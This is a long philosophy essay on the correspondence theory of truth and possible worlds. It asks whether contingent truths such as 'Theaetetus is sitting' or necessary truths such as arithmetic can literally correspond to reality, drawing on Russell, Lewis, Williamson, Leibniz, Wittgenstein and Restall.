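# The correspondence theory of truth and possible worlds: which truths could literally correspond to reality

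## What it means for a truth to correspond to reality

The correspondence theory of truth is the view that a belief or statement is true when it agrees with the way things are. Aristotle held that a person speaks truly when they say that what is real is real and that what is not real is not. In the Middle Ages, Thomas Aquinas described a true judgment as one that conforms to external reality. Most writers of the following centuries thought the point too obvious to discuss. The version philosophers now debate comes from Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell wrote that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact", and false when there is none.

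That line leaves open, among other things, whether every truth has a corresponding fact. "The Moon orbits the Earth" seems to match something in the world. It is much less clear what "three is greater than two" or "there are no hobbits" matches.

### Facts, and states of affairs that obtain

A truthbearer is something that is true or false, such as a sentence, a belief or a proposition. A proposition is what a speaker says in uttering a sentence, so an English speaker and a French speaker can state the same proposition in different words. A fact is a piece of reality that consists of something being so. For example, the Moon's orbiting the Earth is a fact, but the Moon itself is a thing rather than a fact.

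The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, treats two definitions as standard:

1. A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to some fact, and false if and only if it corresponds to no fact.
2. A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains, and false if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that does not obtain.

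A state of affairs is a way for certain things to be, whether or not they are that way. Defenders of the second definition take facts to be the states of affairs that obtain, so the two definitions agree about truth but disagree about falsehood. On Russell's definition, "The Earth orbits the Moon" corresponds to nothing in the world, while on the second it corresponds to the Earth's orbiting the Moon, a state of affairs that somehow exists but does not obtain. Many philosophers are reluctant to accept that reality contains such things (another would be snow's being green).

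The second definition, which uses states of affairs, also has advantages. On a bare reading of Russell's formula, a dog is false because it corresponds to no fact. The second definition avoids this result and leaves room for sentences that are neither true nor false. It also helps with "or". "The Moon orbits the Earth or snow is green" is true, although only its first half corresponds to a fact. Someone who accepts states of affairs can build a fact for the whole sentence out of one state that obtains and one that does not. The choice of definition makes little difference to the question of which truths correspond to reality.

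The choice of truthbearer matters more. Around 1903 Russell thought that a proposition contains the things it is about, so the proposition that the Moon orbits the Earth contains the Moon, the Earth and the relation of orbiting. A true proposition of that sort is hard to distinguish from a fact, and Moore had already concluded that such a truth is a piece of reality and does not correspond to one. J. L. Austin wrote in 1950 that "it takes two to make a truth", but on this view there is only one thing, since the true proposition is the fact. Sentences and beliefs do not raise this difficulty, because a sentence or belief about the Moon does not contain the Moon.

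### Correlation and shared structure

On the thinnest account of correspondence, truths are paired with facts as cloakroom tickets are paired with coats, without having to resemble them. A strict version adds that every truth pairs with exactly one fact and that different truths pair with different facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone openly holds that different truths need different facts. There is little reason to hold it, since "The Moon orbits the Earth" and "The Earth has the Moon in orbit around it" can surely share a fact. Austin defended a correlation theory on which linguistic conventions tie a whole statement to a state of affairs, with no likeness between their parts. But speakers understand endless new sentences, and no community could have adopted a separate convention for each, so something about the parts of a sentence has to fix which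 fact goes with the whole.

The rival account therefore treats correspondence as shared structure, or isomorphism. A sentence and a fact each have constituents in a certain order, and the sentence matches the fact because their constituents match. Order matters as much as the constituents themselves, because the Moon's orbiting the Earth and the Earth's orbiting the Moon have the same constituents, but only the first obtains. This account also answers Berkeley's complaint that an idea can be like nothing but another idea. A sentence about the Moon doesn't have to be round or cratered, because it only has to resemble the fact in how its constituents are arranged.

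Austin suspected that the whole approach reads the features of language back into the world. This is a fair warning, since English grammar treats "the average husband" as if it referred to a particular person. But it is weak as a general refutation, because grammar being misleading in that case is no evidence that it is misleading when we talk about the Moon.

### The literal sense of "correspond"

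Robert Barnard and Terence Horgan made the structural account exact for simple sentences in a 2006 article, and Ulatowski, in *Is Correspondence Truth One or Many?* (2023), quotes their conditions. A sentence corresponds directly to reality when:

1. each name in it picks out an object that belongs to the correct ontology, meaning the accurate inventory of what there is;
2. its predicate expresses a property or relation that belongs to the correct ontology;
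3. those objects have that property, or stand in that relation, in the order given.

"The Moon orbits the Earth" corresponds to reality if reality includes the Moon, the Earth and the relation of orbiting, and if the Moon stands in that relation to the Earth. This is direct correspondence, the literal meaning of "correspond".

Barnard and Horgan (2013), in *The Synthetic Unity of Truth*, themselves think that few truths meet this demanding standard. They hold that truth is always correspondence of some kind, but usually mediated correspondence, which depends on both the world and the standards of a context and does not require a real item for each word. If they are right, a sentence can fail all three conditions and still be true.

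The conditions also cover only simple sentences, those with names and a predicate and no "and", "or" or "not". Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein dealt with the rest in two stages, in the 1918–21 programme known as logical atomism. Simple sentences are true when they correspond to facts. Rules then determine whether compound sentences are true: "p and q" is true when both parts are, "p or q" when at least one is, and "not-p" when p is false. Russell told his audience not to look for an object in the world called "or". On this account, nobody has to believe in a peculiar fact for every logical word. But Russell's 1912 formula no longer holds as it stands, because a compound truth need not have a fact of its own and depends instead on which simple sentences correspond to facts.

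### Truthmakers and necessitation

A truthmaker is something in reality that makes a truthbearer true. Philosophers use the term when they want to leave open what sort of thing that is. A truthmaker is supposed to guarantee that the truthbearer is true, but not by causing it to be true. The Moon's orbit, for example, does not act on the sentence it makes true. According to the principle of necessitation, if T is a truthmaker for p, then it is impossible for T to exist without p being true.

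Some philosophers insist on facts largely because things alone may not necessitate a truth. The Moon, the Earth and the relation of orbiting could all exist without the Moon orbiting the Earth. The Moon might have followed its own path around the Sun while other moons orbited other planets. The existence of these three items therefore doesn't guarantee that the Moon orbits the Earth, but the existence of the fact that it does would guarantee it.

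Truthmaking is a looser relation than correspondence, though. The Moon's orbiting the Earth also guarantees that something orbits the Earth, and that the Moon orbits the Earth or snow is green, without sharing the structure of either truth. A truth can also have many truthmakers. For example, each working communications satellite's orbiting the Earth makes "Something orbits the Earth" true. Truthmaking can't define truth either, since "makes true" already contains "true".

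The essay *A Theory of Correspondence* combines structure with necessitation. It treats facts as arrangements, which are wholes whose parts stand in certain relations. A proposition corresponds to an arrangement if the arrangement's main parts match the parts of the proposition and its existence entails the proposition. Without the entailment condition, the Earth's being heavier than the Moon would correspond to the proposition that the Moon orbits the Earth, because the same two bodies are involved (relations do not count as parts here), even though it entails nothing about orbits. If entailment were enough, one fact would correspond to everything that follows from it. A drawback of the analysis is that it builds propositions out of individual essences, which are properties that one particular thing has essentially and nothing else could have, such as being the Moon. Some philosophers doubt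 that there are any such properties.

### Possible worlds

Philosophers usually make modal words like "impossible" and "guarantee" precise by speaking of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is the way they are. A necessary truth, such as "three is greater than two", holds at every possible world, while a contingent truth fails at some possible world. "The Moon orbits the Earth" is contingent because the Moon might never have formed. Necessitation then means that p is true at every world where T exists.

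A sentence can be true at a possible world without being true. "The Earth has two moons" is false, but it is true at some worlds, in the sense that if one of them had been actual, the Earth would have had two moons. Whether a sentence is true at a world depends on what the sentence means in actual use, not on what people at that world use it to mean. At some worlds people use the numeral "3" for the number one, so their sentence "3 > 2" expresses a falsehood, but "3 > 2" as we use it is still necessarily true.

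Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are. David Lewis held that they are concrete places, as real as this one, and that "actual" works like "here". Robert Stalnaker replied that a way things could have been is a property that a world could have, rather than a world itself, and that a property can exist even if nothing has it. So on Lewis's view a planet much like this one but with two moons exists in another world, whereas on Stalnaker's view a sentence that is true only at some other world matches no concrete situation anywhere.

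### Four answers

One might say that all truths literally correspond to reality, which is the natural reading of Russell's line. The necessity thesis is that only necessary truths do, and the contingency thesis is that only contingent truths do. Some philosophers would say that none do, or at least that correspondence is no part of what truth is. Pragmatists look for truth in the consequences of a belief for inquiry and practice, and deflationists think that "it is true that p" adds nothing of substance to "p".

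The contingency thesis has the clearer historical precedents. David Hume gave one account of truth for relations of ideas and another for matters of fact, and the logical positivists of the twentieth century accepted logical truths while denying that there were logical facts. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), a main advantage of the correspondence theory is that it explains why truth varies with the world. This suggests an argument for the contingency thesis. If the Moon left its orbit, "The Moon orbits the Earth" would stop being true. But nothing could stop three from being greater than two, so arithmetic has no such variation to explain. This weakens the case for arithmetical facts but does not show that there are none.

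One possible argument for the necessity thesis appeals to exactness. Much of what people say, in science as well as in conversation, is true only roughly or only by the standards of the occasion, whereas arithmetic is exactly true. If literal matching has to be exact, perhaps only necessary truths achieve it. But this argument is not enough to support the thesis, because the three conditions for direct correspondence concern how things are, not how they could have been.

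The definition of correspondence determines which truths correspond to reality only once we specify what exists. Ulatowski argues that on the direct view "the number six is even" cannot correspond to anything, because "six" picks out no object. *A Theory of Correspondence* holds that "3 > 2" corresponds to an arrangement of the numbers themselves. The verdicts differ because only the second assumes that numbers exist.

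Anyone who says that only some truths correspond to reality must also explain the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual responses for moral claims, since many people doubt that there are moral facts for them to match: deny that the claims are true or false, call them all false, identify the doubtful facts with facts of a less controversial kind, or accept the doubtful facts anyway. The first two are hard to accept for arithmetic. Another option is pluralism, the view that truth is correspondence for some subjects and something else for others. Pluralists have to explain arguments that mix subjects, such as "Mars has two moons, and two is less than three, so Mars has fewer than three moons." The argument is valid, and valid arguments preserve truth, but if the first premise is true in one way and the second in another, it is not obvious what single property is preserved.

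### How philosophers divide

In 2009, the first survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked faculty at 99 leading departments for their theory of truth. About half accepted or leaned toward correspondence, rather than alternatives such as epistemic theories, which tie truth to what inquirers could justify or verify. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the question with a wider group of 1,785 philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*.

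| Theory of truth | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50.8% | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| Deflationary | 24.8% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| Epistemic | 6.9% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
| Other | 17.5% | 26.4% | 16.8% |

The last column is not comparable with the first because it covers many more departments, allows more than one answer per person, and leaves out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. In the middle column, which follows the 2009 method, support for correspondence is about six points lower than in the first. The only category that grew was "other", which includes skipped questions under that method. Among people who answered both times, support for correspondence fell only from 48.1% to 46.3%.

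Neither survey included a question about which truths correspond to reality. The nearest thing to evidence is a separate 2020 question about abstract objects, the category numbers would belong to. On that question, 38.4% accepted or leaned toward the view that abstract objects exist, and 41.9% accepted or leaned toward the view that they do not.

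## "Theaetetus is sitting": can a contingent truth correspond?

Plato used the sentence "Theaetetus is sitting" in the *Sophist* to solve a puzzle about falsehood. Some Sophists had argued that nobody can judge falsely, because to judge falsely is to judge what is not. What is not isn't there to be judged, so the person judges nothing. Plato replied that a sentence is a complex of words with different functions. The name picks out Theaetetus, and the verb ascribes a state to him. The sentence is true if he is in that state and false if he is in a different one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this account involves only real things, even when the sentence is false. "Theaetetus is flying" ascribes flying, a real state of birds, to a real man who isn't flying.

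This is close to the three conditions for direct correspondence. If reality includes Theaetetus and the property of sitting, and he has that property, then the sentence literally corresponds to reality. It is also contingent, since he could have been standing. (The sentence here is about one particular moment, so it doesn't become false when he gets up.) The sentence therefore looks like a counterexample to the necessity thesis.

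No philosopher seems to have defended the necessity thesis in its bare form, so the case for it has to be reconstructed, mostly from premises that philosophers have held for other reasons.

### Reality as the totality of worlds

Philosophers call David Lewis's view of possible worlds modal realism. On this view the worlds have no connection to one another in space, time or causation. Someone who accepts this could argue as follows:

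1. Reality is everything there is, which is the totality of worlds.
2. The totality could not have been different.
3. So whatever is true of reality as a whole is necessarily true.
4. A contingent truth holds only of our world, which is a small part of reality.
5. A truth corresponds to reality only if it is true of reality as a whole.
6. So only necessary truths correspond to reality.

Lewis accepted the first two premises. *Genuine Modal Realism, the Humean thesis and advanced modalizing* (Roca-Royes 2018) quotes his remark that the totality of worlds "could not have been different".

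Dorr (2010), who isn't a modal realist himself, explains the third step in *How to be a modal realist*. Suppose that no swan in our universe is blue but some swans in another universe are. A person who says "there are no blue swans" is normally right, just as a person who looks into an empty fridge and says "there is no beer" is right even if the shops are full of it, because both are talking about only some of the things there are. But if the speaker means absolutely everything there is, the sentence is false, and it could not have been true, because a blue swan in any world is one of the things there are. Dorr concludes that when a sentence has no names and no tacit restriction, a modal realist should call it necessary if it is true and impossible if it is false. Lewis himself held that our knowledge that there are donkeys at our world is contingent, but our knowledge that there are donkeys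 at some world is necessary.

The fifth premise gets some support from Lewis's *Anselm and Actuality* (1970), which classes "actual" with "here" as an indexical, a word whose reference depends on where or when someone uses it. At any world, "actual" refers to that world, so the inhabitants of every world can truly call their own world actual, but not all worlds. Lewis thought the strongest evidence for this account was that it explains how we know that we are actual. If actuality were a special feature of one world, we would need evidence that our world has it. But there are merely possible philosophers who have the same evidence and are just as sure that they are actual. On the indexical account, "I am actual" is as certain as "I am here". And if "actual" only indicates where we are, then a truth about the actual world is a truth about our own location, and it may seem parochial to describe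 it as matching reality.

Lewis's evidence doesn't quite establish this. Bricker (2014) agrees that the concept of actuality is indexical, and that this is why we can't be wrong about being actual. But he holds that the property we pick out with the concept is absolute, so some things have it and others simply lack it.

In any case, the fifth premise is too strong. *A Theory of Correspondence* describes correspondence as a relation between a proposition and part of the world, so a proposition can correspond by matching only a part. "Three is greater than two" isn't about the totality of worlds either, so the premise would disqualify most necessary truths as well as contingent ones. What a speaker says determines which part is relevant, so rain in Sparta doesn't make "It is raining" true when said in Athens. This also answers a defender who might object that matching a part is too easy because,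 on Lewis's view, "some swans are blue" matches a part of reality yet is false when we say it.

On Lewis's own view, the argument also fails for Plato's sentence. The third step holds only for truths stated in general terms, and "Theaetetus is sitting" contains a name. Lewis thought that Theaetetus exists in just one world, and that other worlds contain his counterparts, who resemble him closely enough to represent what might have happened to him. The sentence is contingent because some of these counterparts are standing. But it needs no tacit "here" to make it true, because someone who could survey the totality of worlds would still find Theaetetus in it, sitting.

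Roca-Royes argues that even if the totality of worlds is fixed, it doesn't follow that each world is fixed or that Theaetetus had to sit. The overall pattern could stay the same while different worlds occupied different places in it, so our world might have been the way some other world is. But she thinks this creates a problem for Lewis, who denied that there are necessary connections between distinct things. If our world had been different, another world would have had to be different too to keep the pattern.

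Actualists, who hold that everything that exists is actual, reject the argument's first premise. *Modal Realism, Counterpart Theory, and Unactualized Possibilities* (2014) describes an objection Lewis considered, that everything is actual simply because of what "actual" means. If actualists are right, reality as a whole includes Theaetetus's sitting and could have been different. The second premise is also open to doubt. Brian Skyrms remarked in 1976 that we can always ask whether reality could have been different from what the modal realist describes, and that the reasonable answer is yes.

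### Truthmakers that could not fail to exist

A better argument, which needs no other universes, starts from truthmakers:

1. If a truth corresponds to reality, then something in reality is its truthmaker.
2. If T is a truthmaker for p, then necessarily, if T exists, p is true.
3. Everything that exists exists necessarily.
4. So every truth that corresponds to reality is necessary.

Let T be the fact of Theaetetus's sitting. He is sitting at every world where T exists (second premise), and T exists at every world (third premise), so he is sitting at every world. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily" and p for "Theaetetus is sitting", □(T exists → p) and □(T exists) together entail □p. If every truth has a truthmaker, as David Armstrong held, then every truth is necessary by the same argument. Timothy Williamson calls this result "modal collapse".

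Hardly any truthmaker theorists want this conclusion. *Truthmakers* (Rodriguez-Pereyra 2006) reports that they are usually willing to let necessary truths lack truthmakers, but not contingent ones. That position is almost the reverse of the necessity thesis.

The third premise is called necessitism, and it sounds incredible. Theaetetus's parents might never have met. But Rodriguez-Pereyra shows how it follows from a principle of modal logic, the converse Barcan formula:

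□∀x Fx → ∀x □Fx

In words, if necessarily everything is F, then everything is necessarily F. The things there are at any world exist at that world, so necessarily everything exists. Replacing "is F" with "exists" in the principle, it follows that everything exists necessarily.

The natural reply is that the two halves of the formula make different claims. "Necessarily, everything exists" means that in each world, everything in that world exists. "Everything exists necessarily" means that everything in our world exists in every world. In a world where Theaetetus's parents never met, everything in that world exists, but Theaetetus doesn't exist there.

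This reply requires a change to ordinary logic, which lets us infer "Theaetetus is F" from "everything is F". If that is a law of logic, it holds at every world, so if everything is F at every world, then Theaetetus is F at every world. The same goes for anything else we might name, which gives us the converse Barcan formula. To block it, we have to weaken the law so that "everything is F" implies only that Theaetetus is F *if he exists*. That seems a small concession to make to avoid necessitism, but Williamson prefers the stronger and simpler logic.

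In a 1999 paper, Williamson keeps the converse Barcan formula and uses this reasoning to argue against truthmakers. He grants that something makes every truth true, but his reading of this involves no objects. If Theaetetus is sitting, then for some p, p is the case and, necessarily, if p then Theaetetus is sitting. This always holds, because we can take p to be that Theaetetus is sitting.

Asay, in *Logic and/of Truthmaking*, objects that this reading discards what made truthmakers interesting. By Williamson's standard, a person could accept that there are pandas while leaving pandas off their list of what exists, as long as they accepted another claim that entails it, such as that pandas live in Sichuan. Asay also complains that Williamson finds facts dubious as objects but believes in stranger ones himself, such as the thing that Wittgenstein could have fathered but didn't, which on Williamson's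 view exists, though not concretely. Asay concludes that Williamson has shown only that people who accept the formula should reject truthmakers.

I̶n̶ ̶fact, even someone who sides with Williamson has no reason to accept the necessity thesis.

Bricker (2014), in *The Methodology of Modal Logic as Metaphysics*, sums up necessitism as the view that which things exist is necessary, although how they are may be contingent. On this view, Theaetetus and the property of sitting exist at every world, but he has the property at only some of them. The three conditions for direct correspondence require only the man, the property and his having it, not a further object, the fact, whose existence guarantees the truth. A necessitist can therefore keep direct correspondence and reject the first premise. Khlentzos (2000), in *What in the World Could Correspond to Truth?*, argues on other grounds that the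 correspondence theory is better off without the principle that every truth has a truthmaker.

The argument is a bigger problem for people who define correspondence partly by necessitation, as *A Theory of Correspondence* does, but they have at least three ways to answer it.

They can say that facts exist contingently, so that the fact that Theaetetus is sitting does not exist at worlds where he is standing. Bricker reports that most contemporary modal metaphysicians reject necessitism, and Nencha calls it "strongly counter-intuitive". But Williamson also argues directly for necessitism. If Theaetetus had not existed, the proposition that he does not exist would have been true. To be true, it would have had to exist, and since it is about him, he would have had to exist too. The best answer is that a proposition can be true at a world without existing there, just as "Nobody ever speaks" is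 true at a silent world although nobody there says it.

A second option is to weaken necessitation. *Identities, Distinctnesses, Truthmakers, Indiscernibility Principles* describes a proposal by Josh Parsons, on which a thing makes a sentence true if its existing with the qualities it actually has is enough for the sentence to be true. Theaetetus himself can then make it true that he is sitting, if we treat sitting as a matter of posture. Briggs, in *Truthmaking without necessitation*, similarly requires only that the existence of a suitable duplicate of the truthmaker entail the truth. Modal collapse no longer follows, because even if Theaetetus existed at every world, his posture would vary between them. The proposal is less promising for "Theaetetus is sitting near Socrates", since Theaetetus's own qualities don't determine where Socrates is.

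In *Things qua truthmakers*, Lewis (2003) keeps necessitation without adding facts to the world. His example is a black cat called Long. Long might have been striped, so Long's existence doesn't seem to guarantee that Long is black. But for Lewis, a thing exists at another world only by having a counterpart there, and which things count as its counterparts depends on how we are thinking of it. A clay statue could survive squashing if we think of it as a lump, but not if we think of it as a statue, although there is only one object. Lewis introduces "Long qua black" as another name for Long, under which only black things count as Long's counterparts. Long qua black therefore exists only at worlds where Long is black. Likewise, "Theaetetus qua sitting" is another name for Theaetetus, and under that name he exists only at worlds where he has a sitting counterpart.

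Lewis noticed that this invites parody. "Long qua unaccompanied by unicorns" would make it true that there are no unicorns, which seems to have little to do with the cat. I think the parody is a serious problem for anyone who wants truthmakers to explain truths, because one can write almost any truth into a counterpart relation. It matters less if the aim is only to show that a theory that requires necessitation can still include contingent truths.

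### Predicates contained in their subjects

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz told Antoine Arnauld in 1686 that in every true affirmative proposition the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate. This is plausible for "bachelors are unmarried". Leibniz thought it held for individuals too. Each person has a complete concept, and anyone who grasped it fully could read off everything that ever happens to that person. Julius Caesar's includes crossing the Rubicon, and Theaetetus's includes sitting at the moment in question. This suggests another argument:

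1. A proposition is true only if its subject's concept contains its predicate's concept.
2. A concept could not have contained anything other than what it does contain.
3. So every truth is necessary, including every truth that corresponds to reality.

Arnauld objected that on this view everything happens to people by a "more than fatal necessity". Leibniz's best-known defence was that contingent truths require an infinite analysis. To prove a necessary truth, we replace terms with their definitions until we reach an identity. "A square has four sides" becomes "a four-sided figure with equal sides and right angles has four sides", which is an identity. With "Theaetetus is sitting" the analysis never ends, because Theaetetus's complete concept involves his relations to everything else in the universe. Even God does not see the end, since there isn't one, but God sees at once that the concept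 contains the predicate.

Leibniz compared this with ratios between lengths. If one length is 12 units and another is 3, repeated division soon finds a common measure. The diagonal and side of a square have none, and the division goes on forever:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Robert Adams called one difficulty with this defence the problem of the lucky proof. Even if Theaetetus's concept has infinitely many components, someone analysing it might find "sitting" among the first few, making the proof finite. Leibniz could reply that a proof must also show that the whole concept is consistent, which requires going through all of it. But the bigger problem is that the length of a proof has no obvious bearing on whether things could have been otherwise, because a concept that contains a predicate does so however long it takes to find it.

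Leibniz had another defence that seems stronger. "Theaetetus is sitting" implies that Theaetetus exists, and God could have created other people instead. That would make the sentence contingent, even though Theaetetus himself could not have been standing at that moment, only someone very like him.

Baruch Spinoza accepted the necessity. In the *Ethics* (1677) he argued that everything follows from God's nature, that God exists necessarily, and that things could not have happened in any other way or order. He held that we call something contingent only because we don't know its causes. Commentators disagree about how far he meant this to go. Edwin Curley took Spinoza to hold that each finite event is necessary given earlier ones, but that the whole series is not necessary in itself. On this reading, Theaetetus might have been standing if the whole series had been different, so he is not sitting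 in every possible world. Don Garrett argued that Spinoza thought there was only one way for things to be. On his reading, the necessity thesis is true but excludes nothing, because there are no contingent truths, and "Theaetetus is sitting" would correspond to reality as well as any theorem does.

The first premise is the weak point in Leibniz's version. People can use the name "Theaetetus" to talk about Theaetetus while knowing hardly anything about him, so there is little reason to think the name expresses a complete concept. Direct correspondence requires only that the name refer to the man and that he be sitting. Containment is a relation between two concepts, so Leibniz needs a further argument to show that truth about a man always depends on it.

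### "If it corresponds, it must be true"

The simplest argument for the necessity thesis rests on an ambiguity. Everyone who accepts the correspondence theory can agree that if a statement corresponds to reality, it must be true. That could mean either of two things:

- Necessarily, if a statement corresponds to reality, it is true: □(C → p).
- If a statement corresponds to reality, it is necessarily true: C → □p.

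The correspondence theory supports only the first reading, that necessarily, if a sentence corresponds, it is true. The necessity thesis needs the second, that if a sentence corresponds, it is necessarily true. Suppose Theaetetus is sitting at one world and standing at another. "Theaetetus is sitting" is true and corresponds to how things are at the world where he is sitting, but it is false and does not correspond at the world where he is standing. Both worlds fit the first reading, because the sentence does not correspond at either without being true. The second reading fails at the world where he is sitting, because the sentence corresponds there but is not necessary.

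Medieval philosophers knew this distinction well. In discussing whether God's knowledge makes everything necessary, Thomas Aquinas considered the example that if someone sees Socrates sitting, then Socrates must be sitting. Aquinas called this the necessity of a consequence, meaning that one thing follows from the other, and said that Socrates could still have been standing.

The same ambiguity can arise with facts. The fact of Theaetetus's sitting could not have existed without his sitting, but a sentence corresponding to it could still have been false, because the fact might not have existed. The argument from truthmakers therefore needs necessitism as well as necessitation.

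### Truth and truth at a world

It is still somewhat odd to say that a contingent truth matches reality when it is true at some worlds and false at others. Actualists such as Robert Adams and Alvin Plantinga answer by explaining truth at a world without appealing to matching.

For Adams, a possible world is a kind of story, a set of propositions that could all be true together and that includes, for every proposition, either it or its negation. A proposition is true at a world if it belongs to the story. For Plantinga, a world is a state of affairs that settles every question, and a proposition is true at that world if the state of affairs could not obtain without the proposition being true. Neither account requires "Theaetetus is standing" to match a standing man in order to be true at a world. An actualist would naturally say that a proposition is true, rather than just true at some world,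 if it corresponds to the one concrete universe. The actual world is then the story whose propositions are all true. Adams and Plantinga both insist on explaining truth first and then using it to explain truth at the actual world.

On this view, Plato's sentence is contingently true because it corresponds to the universe but some consistent stories leave it out. Lewis instead treats truth at another world as matching another concrete universe, and plain truth as truth at our own.

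Actualists also face a difficulty. "Theaetetus could have been standing" is true, not merely true at some world, so if truth is correspondence to the concrete universe, the sentence must correspond to something in it. Yet Theaetetus is sitting. Actualists explain the possibility by saying that there is a story in which he stands, but such a story is a set of propositions, which is an abstract object and not part of the concrete universe.

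An actualist could take truth as a basic notion, as Adams suggested. But then it is hard to explain how truth differs from truth at a world, which is what the account was meant to do. It seems better to let reality include abstract objects as well as concrete ones. Actualism requires everything to be actual but allows some things to be abstract, so the story in which Theaetetus stands can actually exist even though some of its propositions are false.

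An actualist who explains possibilities with stories has to give up the view that truth is correspondence to the concrete universe alone. "Theaetetus is sitting" may need only a man and his posture, but the stories are abstract objects, and this actualist already counts them as part of the reality that truths correspond to. That makes it harder to object to including numbers too.

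## "Two plus two is four": do necessary truths correspond to anything?

If numbers exist, "two plus two is four" meets the conditions for direct correspondence as easily as "Theaetetus is sitting" does. "Two" and "four" name numbers, the rest of the sentence expresses a relation (that of one number being the sum of two others), and the numbers stand in that relation. Platonists believe that numbers exist outside space and time, independently of anyone's thoughts. A platonist who accepts the direct account should therefore reject the claim that only contingent truths correspond to reality (the contingency thesis).

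Supporters of the contingency thesis can accept that two plus two is four and say it is true for some reason other than matching the world. Most of them have looked for that reason in our ideas or our language.

### Truths that rule nothing out

Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes truth as agreement either with "the real relations of ideas" or with "real existence and matter of fact". On this view we find out that two plus two is four by comparing ideas, without checking what exists. But Hume called both cases "agreement", so he didn't quite hold the contingency thesis. For him an arithmetical truth matches a relation between ideas. That is hard to accept if ideas exist only in minds, since two plus two was presumably four before there were any minds.

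Wittgenstein came closer to the thesis in the *Tractatus* (1921). He thought that a simple sentence is a picture, because its names stand for objects and their arrangement represents an arrangement of those objects. Whether a compound sentence is true depends on which simple sentences are true. Simons, in *Winnowing Wittgenstein*, gives the example of "p and (q or r)". Its three simple sentences can be true or false in eight combinations. The compound is true in three of them, so asserting it rules out the other five. "p or not-p" is true in all eight, so asserting it rules out none. Wittgenstein called such sentences tautologies and said that they are not pictures of reality. He remarked that someone who knows only that it is either raining or not raining knows nothing about the weather.

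He also argued that logical words don't stand for anything. If "not" named something in the world, then "it is not the case that it is not raining" would mention that thing twice, yet it means the same as "it is raining", which doesn't mention it at all. It makes more sense to say that "not" reverses the conditions in which a sentence is true, and a second "not" reverses them back.

This is persuasive about "it is raining or it is not raining", but it doesn't settle anything about "two plus two is four", which contains no "or" or "not" and seems to mention numbers. Wittgenstein put equations in a separate category from tautologies. The logical positivists, a group centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, treated both arithmetic and logic as analytic, meaning true because of what words mean. Shieh, in *Modality*, warns that this picture of the positivists is simplified, and that it doesn't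 fit the earlier philosophers who founded their tradition at all. Gottlob Frege thought that arithmetic follows from logic and definitions, but like Russell and Moore, he also thought that logic describes a reality independent of minds and language. So on Frege's view, arithmetic could be analytic and still describe something.

It is also doubtful that definitions are enough. Leibniz tried to prove that two plus two is four by defining 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1:

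2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

Frege noticed that Leibniz's proof moves the brackets, which his definitions of the numbers don't allow. The proof also needs a general law, that a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. A positivist could reply that this law is part of the meaning of "plus", but the meanings of our words only determine which claim we make with a sentence. If English speakers had used "four" differently, two and two would still have made four.

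Possible worlds give the contingency thesis an argument that doesn't depend on any view about meaning:

1. If a truth corresponds to reality, then someone who learns it learns something about which world is the actual one.
2. A necessary truth holds at every world, so nobody can learn from it which world is the actual one.
3. So no necessary truth corresponds to reality.

The trouble with this is that it runs together what a sentence is about and which worlds it excludes. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. It excludes the same worlds as "bachelors are unmarried", namely none, yet mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it. Read, in *Necessary truth and proof*, mentions this contrast as a standard objection to the idea that necessary truths are true by convention. It counts against the argument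 from possible worlds too, because the theorem is plainly about numbers and the sentence about bachelors is not. Perhaps there are no numbers for it to be about. But that would need a separate argument, and the fact that arithmetic holds at every world isn't one. (The argument would also exclude "water is H2O", which many philosophers consider necessary even though chemists discovered it by experiment.)

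### Restall's collapse

A different worry is that necessary truths have too many truthmakers to correspond to anything in particular. Under the principle of necessitation, a truthmaker guarantees the truth it makes true. Many philosophers go further and define a truthmaker as anything whose existence guarantees a truth. But two plus two is four at every world, so the existence of any given thing guarantees it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the leftovers in your refrigerator would then make it true that two plus two is four.

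Restall (1996), in *Truthmakers, Entailment and Necessity*, showed that the definition has much worse results when combined with the disjunction thesis, which is that whatever makes "p or q" true makes p true or makes q true. Take an ice floe in the Antarctic:

1. "Grass is green or grass is not green" is true at every world, including every world where the ice floe exists.
2. By the definition, the ice floe makes it true that grass is green or grass is not green.
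3. By the disjunction thesis, the ice floe either makes it true that grass is green or makes it true that grass is not green.
4. Nothing makes a falsehood true, and it is false that grass is not green.
5. So the ice floe makes it true that grass is green.

The same argument works for any object and any truth, so it implies that every object makes every truth true. This conclusion conflicts with the definition that led to it, because the ice floe could have existed without any green grass. We therefore have to reject either the definition or the disjunction thesis.

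Read rejected the disjunction thesis in 2000. Suppose that only two horses are running in a race and the rules don't allow a tie. The set-up guarantees that one horse or the other will win, but not which one. If the set-up makes the disjunction true, the disjunction thesis is false. One could answer that the set-up only ensures that there will be a winner, and that the winning horse's crossing the line makes the disjunction true. This answer is attractive, but it means giving up the idea that whatever guarantees a truth makes it true. *Disjunctions, Conjunctions, and their Truthmakers* (2009) offers further counterexamples to the thesis. Restall conceded in a 2008 postscript that one of his original arguments was too quick, but he still holds the thesis, now along with the view that there is more than one kind of truthmaking.

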